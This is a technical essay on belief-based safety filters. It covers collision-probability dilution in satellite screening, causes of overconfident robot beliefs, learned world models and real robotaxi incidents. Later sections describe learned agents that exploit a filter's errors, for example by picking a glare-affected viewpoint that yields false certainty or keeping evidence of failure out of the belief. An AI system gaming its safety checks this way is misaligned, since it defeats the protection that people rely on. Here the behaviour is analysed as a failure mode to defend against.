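Satellite operators regularly receive warnings that another satellite or a piece of debris will pass close by. They call such an encounter a conjunction and must decide whether to move their satellite. The usual calculation looks at the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion. The objects collide if their distance in that plane is less than their combined radius R. If the predicted position is a direct hit and the uncertainty is a circular bell curve with standard deviation S, the probability of a collision is

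1 − e^(−R²/2S²)

The table shows the result for a combined radius of 20 m. Operators typically move the satellite if the probability is above 0.01%.

| Standard deviation of the relative position | Predicted direct hit | Predicted miss by 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 39% | 0.001% |
| 70 m | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

With a standard deviation of 200 m, a predicted direct hit gives a collision probability well above the threshold for a manoeuvre. With 2,000 m, the same prediction gives a probability below the threshold, so worse tracking data prevent the alarm. In the last row, the probability is nearly the same whether the data predict a hit or a miss. Above about 1,400 m, no measurement could trigger a manoeuvre.

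Aerospace researchers call this effect probability dilution. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) points out that it is not rare, because satellites are only metres across while uncertainties in their positions are usually hundreds of metres and can grow to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead. If the standard deviation is ten times the satellites' combined radius, the calculation always gives at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss each other, even if they are about to collide.

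Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 0.044%, which NASA's analysts used to mark high-risk conjunctions. It would flag 91% of impending head-on collisions when the standard deviation is ten times the combined radius, 65% at 20 times, and none above about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, it would therefore flag no collisions until the standard deviation fell below about 170 m.

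### Why a flat wall behaves differently

Dilution occurs because the dangerous region is bounded. As the bell curve spreads out, its peak gets lower, and the probability inside a region of fixed size eventually falls towards zero. The dangerous region behind a flat wall is unbounded, so if the estimate is on the safe side, a wider bell curve puts more probability behind the wall, and the computed risk rises steadily towards 50%.

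The shape that a filter uses for an obstacle therefore affects whether dilution occurs. Vahs and colleagues replace a round obstacle with a flat boundary facing the robot, mainly to simplify the calculation, but this also prevents dilution. With an obstacle radius of 20 m, a standard deviation of 2,000 m and a 1% limit, their filter would require an estimated distance of about 4.7 km from the obstacle's centre. That is hardly practical, but the filter does not treat high uncertainty as evidence of safety. The obstacle in Paudel and Borquez's filter grows with the uncertainty, which also prevents dilution.

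Filters that add up the probabilities of the unsafe states have no such protection. Suppose a robot's belief is uniform over a grid of 10,000 cells, 50 of which contain pits, and stays uniform after every move. The computed probability of falling into a pit is 0.5%, so a filter with a 1% limit allows the move even if the robot is next to a pit. A shield that tracks the belief support would block the move.

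### Is the diluted probability wrong?

The grid filter's calculation is correct if someone really placed the robot at random, because only one such move in 200 ends in a pit. Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019), in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, make a similar point with two cars in a large car park. If all we know is that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not next to each other. But that is because two particular cars rarely end up side by side, and better information might show that these two did.

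The dispute is partly about which frequency to limit. Suppose only one crossing in 200 is blocked and the robot's sensor is broken, so it reports "clear" or "blocked" at random. An accurate belief in "blocked" stays at 0.5%, so a filter that allows up to a 1% risk of collision lets the robot cross every time. Collisions occur in 0.5% of crossings, which is within the guaranteed limit, but the filter has not prevented any of them. A chance constraint limits the fraction of allowed actions that cause harm, but not the fraction of real dangers that the filter misses, which is what concerns Balch and colleagues.

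Even the promised frequency requires the right starting distribution, or prior. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman identify the prior behind the usual collision calculation. Sensor tests measure how estimates scatter around a satellite's true position, but the calculation requires the distribution of the true position around the estimate, which Bayes' rule can give only with a prior. The standard formula corresponds to a uniform prior, in which every relative position of the two objects in an infinite plane is initially equally likely. Morris and colleagues therefore regard the result as a degree of belief that may not match the long-run frequency of collisions.

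One study used tracking data from 2021 to 2024 to compare two measures of how well a 0.01% collision-probability threshold protects three spacecraft. The first is the average probability that the rule would detect a direct hit, which requires a correct model of the measurement errors but no prior. The second is the reduction in risk calculated from the collision probabilities themselves.

| Spacecraft | Share of direct hits detected | Risk reduction implied by the collision probabilities |
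|---|---|---|
| Terra | 71% | 91% |
| Fermi | 39% | 46% |
| NOAA 20 | 70% | 67% |

For Terra, an operator who trusted the computed probabilities would expect to avoid 91% of collisions, but the rule would detect only 71%. The two figures are much closer for the other spacecraft.

It is less clear whether the probabilities are too low overall. Morris and colleagues also compared the accumulated collision probability with a model that treats debris somewhat like a gas and estimates how often objects hit a satellite. The two roughly agreed for NOAA 20. For another satellite, ICESat-2, the accumulated probability was much higher than the debris model's estimate, although a uniform prior should make it too low. At least one of the two methods must be wrong for ICESat-2, but the comparison does not show which.

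### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general problem with using probability to express uncertainty about a fixed fact. They consider any method that turns data into a probability density with a finite maximum for a continuous quantity, such as a position. They prove that, whatever the quantity's true value, there is a false statement about it that the method will give at least 99% confidence in at least 95% of repeated measurements. The same holds for any other confidence level and frequency below 100%.

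The proof starts with a height that the density's peak stays below in at least 95% of repetitions. It then uses a region around the true value, small enough that its volume times this height is at most 1%. In those repetitions, the method gives the region a probability of at most 1%, so it gives a probability of at least 99% to the statement "θ is outside this region", which is false because the region contains the true value.

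Balch and colleagues accept that the theorem matters only if an affected statement is of practical interest, and that analysts have to check this case by case. The false statement depends on the unknown truth, and the region can be too small to matter. For example, a low probability that a satellite is inside one particular cubic millimetre misleads no one. Satellite screening clearly meets the condition, because the collision region is fixed in advance and small compared with the uncertainty, and "the satellites will miss" is the statement the operator cares about.

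They trace the problem to the rule that probabilities must add up to one. When the data are poor, an analyst should be reluctant to believe either "collision" or "no collision", but a low probability for one means a high probability for the other.

The proposed alternative is to limit how often a method gives high confidence to false statements. At most 1% of repeated measurements may give 99% confidence or more to any particular false statement, and the corresponding limit applies at every other confidence level. Ordinary confidence regions meet this condition if the analyst believes only what follows from the true value being inside the region. For satellites, the operator draws an ellipsoid around each predicted position and manoeuvres if the gap between the ellipsoids is smaller than the satellites' combined radius. With ellipsoids of four standard deviations, the operator would miss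 an impending collision at most 0.23% of the time. Greater uncertainty makes the ellipsoids larger, so poor data lead to more manoeuvres.

This rule needs no prior, but it still depends on the covariance being correct. If the true spread were twice the computed one, each ellipsoid would fail to contain its satellite 26% of the time instead of 0.1%. Using ellipsoids therefore solves the problem of vague beliefs but does not protect against overconfident ones.

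### The statisticians' replies

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, attribute the problem to the prior rather than to probability itself. A prior that is uniform over positions puts more probability on large distances from a point than on small ones, because more area lies far from the point than close to it. When the data are noisy, the prior dominates the result.

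One proposal is to use a confidence distribution for the distance itself. It looks like a Bayesian belief, but it is constructed so that its intervals contain the true distance at the stated rate. In one example, the two satellites have a combined radius of 2, the measured distance is 5 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5. The Bayesian calculation gives a collision probability of about 5%, while the confidence distribution gives 22%. In simulations of satellites that were just barely on a collision course, with 100,000 simulated measurements for each noise level, the Bayesian confidence in a miss kept rising as the noise grew. The confidence distribution wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss only 5% of the time.

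Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that confidence distributions are reliable only for one-sided statements, such as "the distance is less than 2". When the true distance was 2, the same distribution tended to give high confidence to the false statement that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5. They concede that a satellite operator needs only the one-sided statement, so the method can work for this decision.

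The exchange narrows the disagreement considerably. A designer can build a probability distribution that gives a reliable answer to one question about one hazard. But a safety filter over beliefs typically uses one distribution to check many hazards, and neither side offers a distribution that is reliable for every question at once.

### What it costs to act on vague beliefs

NASA's analysts agree that dilution can give a false sense of safety, but they object that the remedies would require action too often. Hejduk and colleagues reviewed about 11,000 conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft and counted how many of those with diluted probabilities would have required action under each rule. For decisions made one day ahead, the usual 0.01% rule flagged 33. A rule that shrinks the uncertainty step by step and uses the highest resulting probability flagged 75. A version of the ellipsoid rule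 with 95% confidence regions flagged 335, about ten times as many as the usual rule.

Manoeuvres use fuel, interrupt scientific work and carry risks, such as a stuck thruster. Hejduk and colleagues also note that about 95% of the objects that could destroy a satellite are too small to track, and operators accept that risk every day. They conclude that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other and leave the satellite where it is unless there is clear evidence of danger.

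The untracked debris is a good reason to limit the effort put into avoiding tracked objects, but it does not make a low probability from poor data a sign of safety. Hejduk and colleagues' decision table classifies a low probability as "Safe" if the data are good and "No Conclusion" if they are poor. The satellite stays on course in both cases because that is the default.

A safety filter usually has the opposite default, since it should block an action unless there is evidence that the action is safe. Treating "no conclusion" as permission would defeat the filter's purpose, but blocking the action in every such case might leave the robot stuck, which is the equivalent of the tenfold increase in manoeuvres.

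Current practice still follows the collision probability. Hejduk and Snow (2024), in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric*, describe it as "nearly universally adopted", and NASA presumes a miss unless the probability exceeds 0.01%. Some tools add a warning. Satcat's software documentation page *Pc Dilution* describes how the service identifies diluted cases and reports the maximum probability next to the usual one.

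Morris and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2019 paper, are more open to a change. They discuss a test that assumes a direct hit unless the data would be very unlikely if one were coming. With a threshold of 0.01%, the test would detect 99.99% of direct hits but require about eight times as many manoeuvres. With a threshold of 10%, it would still detect 90%, compared with 39% to 71% under the current rule for the three spacecraft in the table. They suggest that a known detection rate could be worth the extra manoeuvres, especially for operators of large constellations whose satellites steer themselves.

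## How do belief models become wrong or overconfident?

A belief becomes overconfident when the controller counts more evidence than it has. Common causes are too few sensor tests, repeated errors that the update treats as independent, and approximations that drop part of the uncertainty. A belief can also be wrong because the model doesn't include the true state, and then more sensor readings cannot correct it.

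### Sensor accuracy estimated from few tests

Scarbro and Mangal warn that error rates estimated from limited data can be badly misleading, especially for rare combinations of state and reading. These are often the combinations that matter for safety. If 2% of crossings are blocked, 1,000 randomly collected test images show only about 20 blocked crossings.

Suppose the sensor misses a blocked crossing 10% of the time, and the designer tests the sensor on 20 blocked crossings. There is a 12% chance that it makes no errors. If the designer then sets the error rate to zero, the robot crosses after one "clear" reading, when the true probability that the crossing is blocked is 10%. There is a 27% chance of exactly one error, which gives an estimated error rate of 5%. With that estimate, the robot computes a 0.3% probability of "blocked" after two "clear" readings and crosses, when the true probability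 is 1.2%. In 39% of such tests, using the observed error rate therefore leads the robot to cross while the true probability is still above its 1% limit.

### Errors that repeat

The update at the crossing multiplies the probabilities of successive readings, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Suppose glare makes the sensor repeat its first reading. Three "clear" readings then contain no more information than one, so the true probability of "blocked" is still 10%. The controller computes 1/730, or 0.14%, and lets the robot cross even though the true risk is ten times the 1% limit. Under a stricter limit of 0.01%, the robot would wait for two more copies of the same reading and then cross at the same 10% risk.

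Continuous measurements have the same problem. Suppose a range finder has a standard deviation of 10 cm, and half of its error variance comes from an offset that stays the same from one reading to the next. A controller that averages 100 readings and treats them as independent computes a standard deviation of 1 cm for the average, but the true standard deviation is 7.1 cm because averaging doesn't reduce the offset. A filter that limits collision risk to 1% would let the robot come within an estimated 2.3 cm of a wall, where the true risk is 37%.

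The designer can add glare to the model as another possible condition. If the controller starts with a 1% probability of glare, its belief that the crossing is blocked is 0.27% after three "clear" readings. After 30 in a row, it rises to 1.9%, because a working sensor would probably have made at least one mistake by then, even at a clear crossing. But if the controller starts with a 10% probability of glare, an unbroken run of "clear" readings never brings the belief below 1.4%, so the robot keeps waiting even when the crossing is clear.

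### Linear approximations that create certainty

An extended Kalman filter can be overconfident because it uses linear approximations for a nonlinear system. Suppose a robot drives 10 m with a heading error θ that has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Its forward progress is 10 cos θ. This curve is flat at θ = 0, so the linear approximation gives 10 m of progress with no uncertainty. The true average is 9.8 m, with a standard deviation of 28 cm. If the robot has to move forward at least 9.9 m before it can turn safely, the filter computes no risk from the heading error, but the robot falls short 48% of the time.

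The best-studied case is simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), in which a robot builds a map while estimating its own position on it. In *A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building*, Julier and Uhlmann (2001) considered a stationary robot that repeatedly measures a stationary landmark. The measurements give the landmark's position relative to the robot but contain no information about the robot's heading, the direction it faces on the map. The extended Kalman filter's estimate of its uncertainty about the heading nevertheless shrank steadily.

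Huang, Mourikis and Roumeliotis explained the cause in *Observability-based Rules for Designing Consistent EKF SLAM Estimators* (2010). At each update, the filter computes a new linear approximation around a slightly different estimate. Each approximation is reasonable alone, but together they make the heading look measurable when it is not. They fix this by choosing the points of approximation so that the heading stays unmeasurable in the combined equations.

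Bailey, Nieto and colleagues (2006) found in *Consistency of the EKF-SLAM Algorithm* that the algorithm's estimates became very overconfident once the true heading uncertainty passed a certain limit. Adding extra noise to the model did not solve the problem, and researchers generally could not detect it without knowing the robot's true position. When the heading uncertainty stayed small, the algorithm remained reliable for a long time. A safety filter that relies on such an estimator may therefore work well in short tests but become unsafe on longer journeys.

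### Lost and missing hypotheses

A particle filter needs no linear approximations, but it can lose an unlikely state when it resamples. After a measurement, the filter gives more weight to the particles that fit the measurement and draws a new sample according to the weights. If the controller at the crossing draws 1,000 particles from the belief after three "clear" readings, there is a 25% chance that none of them is "blocked". If none is, no later step can bring that state back, because the crossing doesn't change. Three "blocked" readings should then return the probability of "blocked" to 50%, but the filter still computes zero.

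With 10,000 particles, the chance of losing the state in that draw is about one in a million. But a larger sample doesn't solve the problem over long runs, because every new draw can lose a state. Bailey, Nieto and Nebot (2006) concluded in *Consistency of the FastSLAM Algorithm* that FastSLAM, a particle-based mapping method, always becomes overconfident eventually, however many particles it uses. Designers often add a few random particles at each step so that a lost state can return.

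Random particles help only if the true state is in the model. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the states in the model, so the controller can become almost certain of one even if none of them is right. Suppose there is a low cable across the crossing, and the sensor reports "clear" in 60% of its readings of the cable. The model contains only the states "clear" and "blocked". The robot keeps taking readings until "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" readings by three, which takes 15 readings on average and is certain to happen eventually. The robot then computes a risk of 0.14%, proceeds, and hits the cable.

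### A different mix of states or a different sensor

A well-tested belief model can still fail in a new place. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. In control-based shift, a new control policy takes the machine into different states, but the probability of each reading in each state stays the same. In deployment shift, those probabilities differ from the ones in the model. Scarbro and Mangal regard some deployment shift as unavoidable, since estimates from finite data never match reality exactly. Fog or a dirty lens can cause a much larger shift.

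Suppose a sensor is right 99% of the time at clear crossings and 80% of the time at blocked ones. If 95% of the test crossings are clear, its overall accuracy is 98%. On a route where half the crossings are blocked, the same sensor's overall accuracy falls to 90%. A safety margin based on the 98% figure would be wrong on the new route, even though the separate accuracies for clear and blocked crossings still hold.

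| Method | Different mix of states | Different observation probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Single overall error rate, including ordinary conformal prediction | Can fail | Can fail |
| Belief with fixed probabilities for each state | Observation model still holds, but the starting distribution may be wrong | Can fail |
| Belief with a range of probabilities for each state | Observation model still holds, with the same caveat | Holds if the true values stay within the ranges |
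| Belief support | Holds if the support includes every possible starting state | Holds unless a reading the model calls impossible can occur |

The distinction also depends on how the designer defines the states. If "blocked" covers both parked vans and fallen cyclists, and the sensor detects vans more reliably, then a "clear" reading at a blocked crossing is more likely on a route where fallen cyclists make up more of the blockages. A change in the situations the robot meets then changes the observation probabilities.

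### When errors fade

Some errors fade because the world changes. If vans come and go, an hour-old mistake about the crossing has little effect on the current belief. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller, 1998) formalizes this for controllers that simplify the belief after every step to save computation. It measures the error by relative entropy, which is zero when two distributions are equal.

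The expected error in the belief stays bounded if the process mixes, meaning that any two current states have some chance of leading to the same next state. The overlap between two current states is the sum, over all next states, of the smaller of their two probabilities of reaching that next state. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap between any two states. Each transition shrinks the error to at most 1 − γ times its previous value, and a measurement doesn't increase it on average. If each simplification of the belief adds at most ε, the expected error therefore never exceeds ε/γ.

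If the crossing switches between clear and blocked with probability 10% per step, γ is 0.2 and the accumulated error is at most five times the error from one simplification. If the crossing never changes, γ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Even a small relative entropy can be too much for a strict filter. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.2, the bound allows an average error of 1.6 percentage points in the probability of "blocked", which is larger than a 1% limit. The theorem also assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are correct.

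Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control*, cover wrong models as well. They measure the distance between two beliefs by how much probability has to move and how far. In simplified form, their result for the expected distance e between the true belief and the controller's belief is

e(next) ≤ K e(now) + ε

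If only the starting distribution is wrong, ε is zero, and the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step when K is below 1. If the transition or observation model is wrong, each update can add as much as ε to the error, and in the long run the average error can reach ε/(1 − K).

One sufficient condition for K < 1 is (1 − γ)(3 − 2q) < 1, where q is the corresponding overlap between the sensor's readings in different states. For a 90% sensor, q is 0.2, so the crossing would need at least a 31% chance of switching at each step to meet this condition. Most real obstacles change far less often. Errors may still fade when the condition fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. In an example from Demirci and colleagues, the state never changes and the sensor is uninformative, so a wrong starting belief stays wrong.

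### When errors accumulate

A wrong starting belief does little damage if the crossing doesn't change and the sensor is useful. If 90% of crossings are blocked but the robot starts by assuming 50%, its odds are wrong by a factor of nine, which one extra "clear" reading corrects. A wrong sensor model does more damage because it distorts the effect of every reading. In the earlier example, where the sensor is 80% accurate but is assumed to be 90% accurate, the odds are wrong by a factor of 2.25 after one "clear" reading, 11 after three and 58 after five. With a risk limit of 0.01%, the robot crosses after five "clear" readings, when the true risk is 0.1%, ten times the limit.

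Dynamics can also magnify a small initial error. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018) gives an example in which the state doubles at every step and the sensor readings are random. A state that starts at exactly zero stays there, but one that starts a millimetre away is more than a metre away after ten steps. The long-run average cost is zero in the first case and one in the second, however small the initial error.

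Kara and Yüksel prove that when later costs are discounted, starting from a wrong distribution adds a cost at most proportional to the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions. The process doesn't have to mix, but the model of the dynamics and sensor must be correct. A weaker kind of closeness, in which the two distributions put probability in nearly the same places, doesn't guarantee that the extra cost is small.

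They show this with a quantity that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The controller's model divides that range into thin stripes and treats every second stripe as impossible. The sensor reports the true value half the time and a random number otherwise. When a reading falls in one of the excluded stripes, the controller treats it as noise, even if it is correct. Making the stripes thinner brings the model as close as we like to the truth in the weaker sense, but the controller's average squared error stays about 19% above the best possible.

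In a similar example from Demirci and colleagues, the sensor model is wrong. The real sensor produces random numbers unrelated to the state, but in the model the two possible states produce readings in alternate stripes, so each reading reveals the state perfectly. The modeled and real readings differ only by tiny distances, so simulated data could look realistic. Yet the controller becomes certain after one reading, and if the two states are equally likely, it is wrong half the time.

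These counterexamples matter because data often provide only the weaker kind of closeness. For a continuous quantity, the distribution formed from past values never becomes close to the true distribution in total variation, however many values are collected. The weaker kind is enough if a small change in the state causes only a small change in the probabilities of the readings, as with ordinary Gaussian sensor noise. *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control* (Kara and Yüksel, 2018), a companion paper on wrong dynamics, similarly finds that closeness in total variation is enough under mild assumptions, while weaker measures require further conditions on the dynamics and the sensor. All these results bound an average cost, so they don't directly bound the probability of harm.

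### Learned states that leave out the danger

The methods so far start with states or quantities that a designer has chosen, but a latent world model learns its own. It compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change after each action. A safety filter can then check the predictions with a classifier trained to recognise danger. If the images don't show a quantity that matters for safety, the latent state may leave it out, and the filter then has no way to represent uncertainty about it.

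Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested safety filters on a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. A filter trained with an ordinary camera and an infrared camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter with only the ordinary camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials.

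The camera-only filter often intervened before the wax overheated, but its emergency action left the pan on the hotplate. In one test sequence, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would cause overheating. Part of the filter's problem was therefore that it had not learned which action was safe.

A simple accuracy test would have hidden much of this. A classifier could tell whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time from the ordinary camera's images and 97% of the time from infrared images. But most images showed safe wax, so a classifier could score well while missing many dangerous cases. Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary camera removed 22% of the uncertainty about safety, while the infrared camera removed 80%.

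In the second experiment, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and it had to avoid spilling the rice. A spill was visible only after it had happened. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated the probability of a spill at less than 20% for over half of the short action sequences that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

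Both problems had partial remedies. Kim and colleagues trained another wax model to predict infrared images from ordinary ones, then ran it with only the ordinary camera. With this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often much earlier than necessary, because the model could not measure the temperature. For the rice, they lowered the risk threshold until the filter would miss about 12% of spills. With either model, the robot then spilled the rice in 14% of trials. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed pouring in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

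Information can also be lost when the camera does show the danger, because the encoder that compresses the images may drop an obstacle that appears in them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* examined this by dividing latent states into small cells. If a safe movement shares a cell with a dangerous one, a filter cannot allow the safe movement without also allowing the dangerous one. This was true of almost every safe movement in a latent state built for planning, but fewer than half in one built for safety. When both filters were set to miss the same share of hazards, the one using the safety latent blocked about half as many safe actions as the one using the planning latent.

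Learned models can also be confidently wrong about dynamics. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives, then added a slippery patch that made the car go 1.5 times as fast. One existing filter measures uncertainty by how much several learned predictors disagree. The predictors had all learned from drives without the patch, so they still agreed, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter checked its safety estimates against the model's own predictions, found them consistent, and also failed. Comparing the predictions with the next camera images revealed the error.

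### The Cruise collision

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how a wrong estimate can make a protective action dangerous. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in its recall report that the software mistook the crash for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible response to many side impacts, but here the car should have stayed where it was. The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that a side camera had shown the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track a person. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

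The taxi did not use a formal belief-space shield, and the reports do not describe a probability that someone was under the car, so the crash cannot be used to estimate how often such shields fail. But it does show that a filter's fallback action needs the same scrutiny as the actions the filter blocks, because the fallback's safety also depends on the hidden state.

A milder case occurred in the same city on 8 May 2025. The robotaxi company Zoox said that an electric scooter rider ran into one of its vehicles and fell beside it. The vehicle then moved off to complete its turn, without touching the rider again. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles to improve how they track people and to stop them from moving when someone may be very close.

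## Can an agent or an opponent exploit errors in the belief?

An error in a belief does more harm when something searches for it, even without bad intent. For example, an agent that looks for the fastest route its filter allows will tend to find routes whose danger the filter underestimates. Another person or machine can also deliberately cause errors in the belief. The clearest experiment on this involves a simulated pedestrian trained to deceive a car.

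### How a search finds the filter's mistakes

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 900 are safe and 100 would cause a collision. The filter allows every safe manoeuvre and wrongly allows each dangerous one with probability 2%, independently of the others. On average it allows 902 manoeuvres, two of them dangerous, so a random choice among the allowed ones causes a collision about 0.2% of the time.

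Now suppose the dangerous manoeuvres are faster because they cut corners, and the planner picks the fastest one the filter allows. The planner then causes a collision whenever the filter allows at least one dangerous manoeuvre, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The filter is as accurate as before, but its accuracy is an average over all manoeuvres, and the planner favours the dangerous ones that the filter wrongly allows. To keep the risk at 1%, the filter could wrongly allow each dangerous manoeuvre only 0.01% of the time.

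The 87% figure assumes that the errors are independent. At the crossing, every way of driving across is dangerous if the crossing is blocked, so a single wrong belief leads the shield to allow all of them. If all 100 errors always occurred together, the planner would find a dangerous manoeuvre only 2% of the time. Most real systems probably fall between these two cases.

The most favorable estimate in a large set is usually too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse, and *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning. If 100 actions all have a true risk of 2% and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, the lowest estimate will be about 1% on average.

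The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) makes this kind of selection. It predicts the risk of each action, discards actions whose predicted risk is above a threshold and takes the most valuable of the rest. If none passes, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk. Its values can include a penalty for risk, but both rules still favour actions whose risk the predictor underestimates.

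Neither an agent nor an opponent could exploit a filter whose belief and model were fully correct, because the filter would compute the right risk for every action. Calibration is a weaker property, and it protects the agent only if it holds for the actions the agent chooses.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same bias when choosing a whole policy. The natural approach is to estimate each candidate's risk and deploy the boldest one that looks safe, which favours candidates whose risk the data understate. Conformal prediction does not automatically prevent this, because its usual guarantee applies to a policy fixed in advance and no longer holds when the agent uses the results to choose one.

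Prinster and colleagues address this problem by ordering the candidates from a known safe policy to the fully optimised one. They accept a candidate only if its estimated risk and that of every more cautious candidate are within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% and the estimated risks, from the most cautious candidate to the boldest, are 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.4% and 0.9%. Picking the boldest candidate within the limit would select the fourth. Their rule selects the second because the third exceeds the limit, so a lucky low estimate for the fourth has no effect. The method needs data from a policy that is already safe, and an environment that stays the same.

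### A fallback can exploit the model too

Like the agent, a learned safety filter searches, usually for the emergency action that its world model predicts to be safest. It can therefore choose an action that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car and two obstacles. The training data contained no drives into one of the obstacles. For such a drive, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A filter trained on these predictions can therefore treat driving into the obstacle as a way to stay safe.

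To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several predictors and treat strong disagreement among them as a failure to avoid, just like a collision. The emergency policy then steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. This method depends on the predictors disagreeing when they are wrong, but in Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery patch, they made the same wrong prediction.

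### Actions that change the belief

An agent can also get a dangerous action past the filter by first changing the belief through its choice of observations. This doesn't work if the model is correct, because a computed risk of 0.14% is then the true risk, wherever the agent chose to look and whenever it chose to stop. If the model is wrong, some choices produce false confidence that an action is safe, and an agent can learn to prefer them.

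Suppose the robot can watch the crossing from two places. Sensor errors are independent at the first, while at the second the unmodelled glare from the earlier example makes the sensor repeat its first reading. The filter again requires three "clear" readings.

| Viewpoint | Chance that the first three readings are "clear" | Share of those crossings that are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 36.5% | 0.14% |
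| Glare | 50% | 10% |

If the robot's reward depends only on travel time and safety is left to the filter, the robot will learn to watch from the place with glare, because the filter lets it through sooner there. It can learn this without a model of glare or of the filter.

There is little direct evidence that agents exploit errors in the belief. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026) identifies another cause of overconfidence in mapping robots, which is mistaking a new place for one already visited. It also describes planners that choose routes to reduce the computed uncertainty. Such a planner could favour routes that create false certainty if its estimator is overconfident, but this is an inference that the paper does not test. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey, warns that inaccurate uncertainty estimates can make a system look for the wrong evidence and strengthen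 a wrong belief, but it reports no experiment showing this.

Some designs reward certainty directly. *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shen and How, 2019) trains an agent to work out whether an approaching stranger is hostile, and part of the agent's reward is higher when its belief is close to 0 or 1. Shen and How interpret this as a reward for correct identification, but an agent that is certain and wrong gets the same bonus. Vahs and colleagues pair a safety filter with a learned controller that seeks out informative measurements, but their simulations used a correct noise model and so could not reveal this problem.

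*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), an early version of the study with the pan of wax, demonstrates a related failure. A simulated vehicle starts at rest on a hot plate. The vehicle is still cool and has time to leave before it burns, but an ordinary camera shows burn marks only after it has left the plate.

Kim and colleagues trained one safety policy with this camera alone and another with an added infrared camera. The policy with the infrared camera drove the vehicle off the plate. The other stayed on the plate until the vehicle overheated, because in its world model burns appeared only on vehicles that had left. They report no failure rate for this behaviour, and the policy was the filter's own emergency policy, so no agent was trying to get around a filter. Still, the result shows that optimising for safety in a learned model can produce actions that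 keep evidence of a failure out of the belief without preventing the failure.

### Opponents that steer the belief

A person who reacts to the machine can do more than wait for an error. Shen and How simulated a checkpoint where an agent could respond to an approaching stranger with a hand signal, a loudspeaker or a flare, and the stranger could stop or keep coming. One agent followed a fixed plan computed with a chance constraint. It gave a hand signal when its belief that the stranger was hostile was low and used the loudspeaker when that belief was higher.

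The hostile stranger then followed a deceptive strategy written by hand. It stopped whenever the agent's belief that it was hostile rose above a chosen level, and advanced again when that belief fell. The agent with the fixed plan ended up much less confident that the stranger was hostile than an agent that chose its signals partly at random, because the stranger could predict how the fixed plan would respond. The two agents performed about equally well against an opponent that had learned its strategy by trial and error. The experiment measured how well the agents recognised hostile strangers, not how often anyone came to harm.

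### A safety filter over positions and beliefs

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, built a safety filter that accounts for deception. In an example from the paper, a car approaches a person crossing the road. The car can see the person's position and movement, but does not know whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, or which of nine roadside points the person is heading for. Someone on foot can move across the road at up to 2 m/s in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 m/s but move in only one direction.

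The car keeps a belief about the type of person and the destination, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each movement. The filter treats this belief as part of the state. Seven variables describe the positions and motion, two give the probabilities of the types and nine those of the destinations, which makes 18 in total. The filter can then use reachability analysis on the combined state, with a value function of the form

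V(x, b) = min { g(x), max over u of min over v of V(x′, b′) }

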